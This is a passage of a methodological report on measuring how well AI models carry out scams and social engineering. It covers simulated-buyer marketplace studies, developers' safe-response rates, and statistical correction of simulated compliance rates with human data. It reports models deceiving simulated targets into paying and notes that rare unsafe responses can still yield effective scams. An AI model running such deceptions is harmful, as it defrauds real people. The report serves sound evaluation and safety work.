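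Criminals ask models for help with social engineering. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, among others. The bans are evidence of attempts, but they don't show how many victims paid.

The second claim, that the model can sustain the conversation, is also well supported within the length tested. Only five of Squire's 1,200 conversations ended without a clear outcome. But the median payment came at the third turn, so the study shows little about longer deceptions. The claim also depends on simulated buyers being about as hard to talk to as real ones, who tend to be blunter and write less.

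An evaluator can support the third claim, that one model is better at deception than another, only if both models face the same target in the same scenario. The missing context also has to affect them about equally, as the earlier comparison of attack types showed. The marketplace study didn't give the models the same target because each model also played its own buyer, so Squire suggests using one fixed buyer model in future. The evaluator also needs enough conversations. The guarded buyer paid Kimi in 19 of 30 conversations and DeepSeek in 15 of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

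The fourth claim, that the attack would succeed against a given share of people, needs all of this plus evidence from real people about the factors in the field-rate formula. Simulated conversations cannot supply that evidence, however many are run.

### What developers and institutes report

In many of the developers' tests, the simulated person is the wrongdoer rather than the victim. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says policy experts write a synthetic user's persona, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays this user and tries to steer the tested model towards something harmful. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Each risk area has its own grading rules, so the company warns against comparing scores between areas. Anthropic continued these tests in its September card for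 Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub a rate of 99% for Claude Haiku 5.5 in election tests run through the company's developer interface, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5. The tests simulate a user who tries to get help breaking the company's election rules, for example by misleading voters, but they don't simulate a voter who might believe the model's output.

A rate of safe responses in simulated scams would likewise measure the model's conduct and not a victim's resistance. The number of victims depends on three things:

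Victims = attempts × P(model goes along) × P(person complies, given that it does)

The safe-response rate helps to estimate how often a model will write a scam, but not how effective the scam would be. A model that responds safely 99% of the time could still write very effective scams in the remaining 1%. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of producing a scam, an attacker who started 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of getting at least one.

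A model may also refuse tasks it could complete, so a low success rate doesn't establish that it lacks the ability. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the safety-trained model refused from the start and completed almost none of the tasks in two scenarios. Those refusals couldn't show how capable the model was. Anthropic assessed its capability separately and judged that it couldn't carry out social engineering at scale without human direction.

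OpenAI used simulated targets in MakeMePay, but its Preparedness Framework ratings no longer cover persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated how often the model produces disallowed content on a sample resembling real user traffic, with identifying details removed. Real people's requests are a better guide to ordinary use than invented ones, but this estimate also measures the model's conduct.

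For Google DeepMind, Squire cites Money Talks, a test from a 2024 paper. It measures how well a model can persuade in a money-giveaway task. Like MakeMePay, it tests ability rather than willingness to run a known scam.

The Anthropic card for Opus 5 reports UK AI Security Institute tests on simulated computer networks rather than simulated people. The model completed one network attack in eight of ten attempts. The institute concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly secured company networks that it has already entered. It noted that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that nobody responded when an intrusion was detected. The tests also skipped the initial break-in, which often involves social engineering. An evaluator could report a simulated scam similarly, naming the kind of target and listing the defences that were absent.

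### Informal validation and statistical correction

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines when researchers may use language models as evidence about people. In one of the two approaches it contrasts, which it calls heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in one setting and then rely on simulated answers alone in a related setting. For example, an effect might go in the same direction in both, or readers might be unable to tell simulated answers from human ones.

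A match between simulated and human results can look like stronger evidence than it is, because a simulator that produces effects almost everywhere will reproduce most of the real ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a test of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

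High accuracy on individual cases isn't enough either. In another study they cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are related to what the researcher is studying. In the earlier time-pressure example, one simulated target matched people's average compliance but didn't show the effect of the deadline.

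Simulated answers can replace human ones without correction only if the model was not trained on the scenarios and its errors do not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident of the second condition would no longer need the simulation.

The other approach, statistical calibration, doesn't require an accurate simulator. Researchers collect human and simulated responses to the same cases, measure the difference, and use it to correct a larger set of simulated results. The paper also accepts simulation as a way to choose which studies to run on people, but warns that a simulated ranking of designs is less fine-grained than it appears.

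### A worked correction

Suppose that 1,000 simulated cases give a success rate of 60%. The evaluator also has 100 matched cases, in which a person and a simulated target with the same background receive the same message. In these, 35% of the people and 62% of the simulated targets comply. The correction is:

Corrected rate = H − λ(Sₘ − S)

Here H is the human rate, Sₘ is the simulated rate in the matched cases, S is the simulated rate in the large set, and λ is the weight given to the simulated data. With full weight (λ = 1), the result is 35 − (62 − 60) = 33%.

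The simulation overstates compliance by 27 points, but this error affects both simulated rates, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The evaluator uses the large set only to check whether the 100 matched cases were typical. The simulated targets complied slightly more often in those cases than elsewhere, so the evaluator lowers the human figure slightly.

Whether this improves the estimate depends on ρ, the correlation between what each person does and what the matching simulated target does. At a correlation of about 0.3, both would comply in 29 of the 100 pairs, only the person in 6, only the simulated target in 33, and neither in 32. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, follows from:

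SE² = (σₕ² + λ²σₛ² − 2λρσₕσₛ)/n + λ²σₛ²/N

There are n = 100 matched cases and N = 1,000 other simulated cases. The standard deviations of individual human and simulated outcomes, σₕ and σₛ, are about 0.48 and 0.49. With full weight, the standard error is 5.9 points, compared with 4.8 for the 100 people alone. The correction makes the estimate less precise because the simulated outcomes add more noise than they remove.

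Full weight helps only when the correlation is above 0.56 with 1,000 simulated cases, or above 0.51 with an unlimited number. It could hardly help in this example, where 35% of people and 62% of simulated targets comply. At those rates, the correlation between their yes-or-no outcomes can't exceed about 0.57, even if every person who complies has a matching simulated target that also complies.

Hullman and colleagues describe methods that choose the weight to make the standard error as small as possible:

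λ = ρσₕ / (σₛ(1 + n/N))

This gives about 0.27 in the example. The last column of the table shows how many people a study would need to reach the same precision without simulated data.

| Weight on simulated data | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 35.0% | 4.8 points | 100 |
| 0.27 | 34.5% | 4.6 points | 109 |
| 1 | 33.0% | 5.9 points | 65 |

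With the best weight, the 1,000 simulated cases are worth about nine extra people, and an unlimited number would be worth only ten. Improving how well the simulator predicts individual responses would help more than running additional conversations.

Real studies have also found modest gains. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas in which 100,000 simulated decisions added to 10,000 human ones were worth at most 1,275 more human decisions. In two social surveys with 100 human responses, the gain was at most 14%. They ask whether a researcher with enough human data for a reliable correction could just as well use the human data alone. In this example, the researcher probably could, unless recruiting each person is expensive.

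The correction assumes that the 100 matched cases are a random sample of the same kinds of case as the other 1,000, and that the model did not train on them. The evaluator also has to estimate the best weight from data on only 100 people, so the real gain may be smaller than the formula implies.

The corrected 34.5% applies only to the conditions in which the people took part. If they were volunteers playing a role, it applies only to such volunteers. The evaluator also cannot subtract the same 27 points from the simulated rate for another attack, because the simulator's error may be different for that attack.

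### Reporting a range

Suppose that the 100 people in the example were attentive, had no way to check the story, and had to complete the act to count as complying. The corrected 34.5% then covers two of the four factors in the field-rate formula, and the evaluator can vary the other two:

Field rate = A × 0.345 × V

A is the share of people who attend to the message, and V is the share of those willing to comply whom no outside check stops. With illustrative values for both, the field rates are:

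| People who attend | 50% pass outside checks | 70% pass | 95% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 35% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 21.7% | 29.5% |

The highest figure is 17 times the lowest, although they all come from the same data. Varying the 34.5% across its 95% confidence interval, about 26% to 43%, would move the middle figure only between about 6% and 11%. Better information about who reads the message would therefore narrow the range more than further tests of compliance. The simulation alone would give 60%, with an interval of only 57% to 63%, but that interval accounts for no source of error except the limited number of conversations.

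An evaluator who knows the type of attack can leave out implausible rows. The 90% row doesn't apply to bulk phishing, and the 10% row doesn't apply to a marketplace scam in which the buyer writes first. Attention and checking can also change together, since people may be more likely to read a message from a colleague's account and less likely to check it. A few realistic combinations are more useful than the extremes of the table.

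An evaluator can also report the conditions under which the attack would matter. The field rate would exceed 10% only if A × V exceeded 0.29. If 70% of willing targets pass outside checks, more than 41% of recipients would have to attend to the message. Someone who knows the organisation can judge whether that is plausible.

Without human data, the evaluator has to make assumptions about compliance too. The resulting range may be too wide to guide a decision, in which case the report should include only the claims about the model.

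### When is a trial on people justified?

Correcting a simulated success rate requires human data, and collecting that data for social engineering usually means deceiving people. Participants may feel humiliated or lose trust in genuine messages, and the experience may be worse for people who have already been defrauded. Simulation avoids this harm, which is a good reason to use it first.

But wrong estimates can also hurt people. If a simulation underestimates how often an attack succeeds, a developer may release a model with too few safeguards, and people who never agreed to take part in a study may lose money. If it overestimates the success rate, the developer may restrict a useful model, or a company may train its staff against an attack that rarely works and neglect a more serious one. Underestimating is usually worse, because a developer can lift a restriction later but victims often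 can't recover their savings.

A trial is most justified when its result could change a decision. Suppose a company would add a safeguard if the field rate were above 10%. If only 10% of recipients attend to the message, every estimate in the table is below 4%, so a trial would deceive people for little benefit. If 35% attend, the estimates run from 6.0% to 11.5%, and a trial might show whether the rate is above 10%. The trial might not need any new deception, because the company may already have records of who opens such messages.

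A trial also needs enough participants to detect the effect being tested, and simulated results can make that number look too small. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion (2024)*, simulations based on interviews with participants exaggerated most effects so much that they implied a need for only 3 to 20 people per condition, while the effects observed in the participants themselves implied 21 to 145. A deception study planned from the smaller numbers would expose people to the deception and probably miss the effect.

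Adding simulated cases to a human trial could reduce the number of people deceived, but not by much. In the worked example, about 92 people and 1,000 simulated cases would give the same precision as 100 people alone.

Some researchers have suggested using simulation where a human study would be too risky. Hullman and colleagues give the example of new levels of ethical risk in designs like the Stanford Prison experiment, which assigned volunteers to act as prisoners and guards. Researchers could validate such a simulation only on milder cases and would have to assume it stayed accurate in severe ones. Family-emergency calls and romance fraud present the same problem, since a simulator that predicts who clicks on a harmless link may still be wrong about who sends savings to a caller posing as a grandchild.

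For those attacks, researchers can still study parts of the process without frightening anyone or taking their money. Telephone records can show how often people answer unknown numbers, and banks may know how often their questions stop a payment. Volunteers can agree in advance to play the target. This evidence would narrow the estimates for attention and checking. The effect of real fear or attachment on compliance would remain an assumption, so the evaluator should report a range for it.
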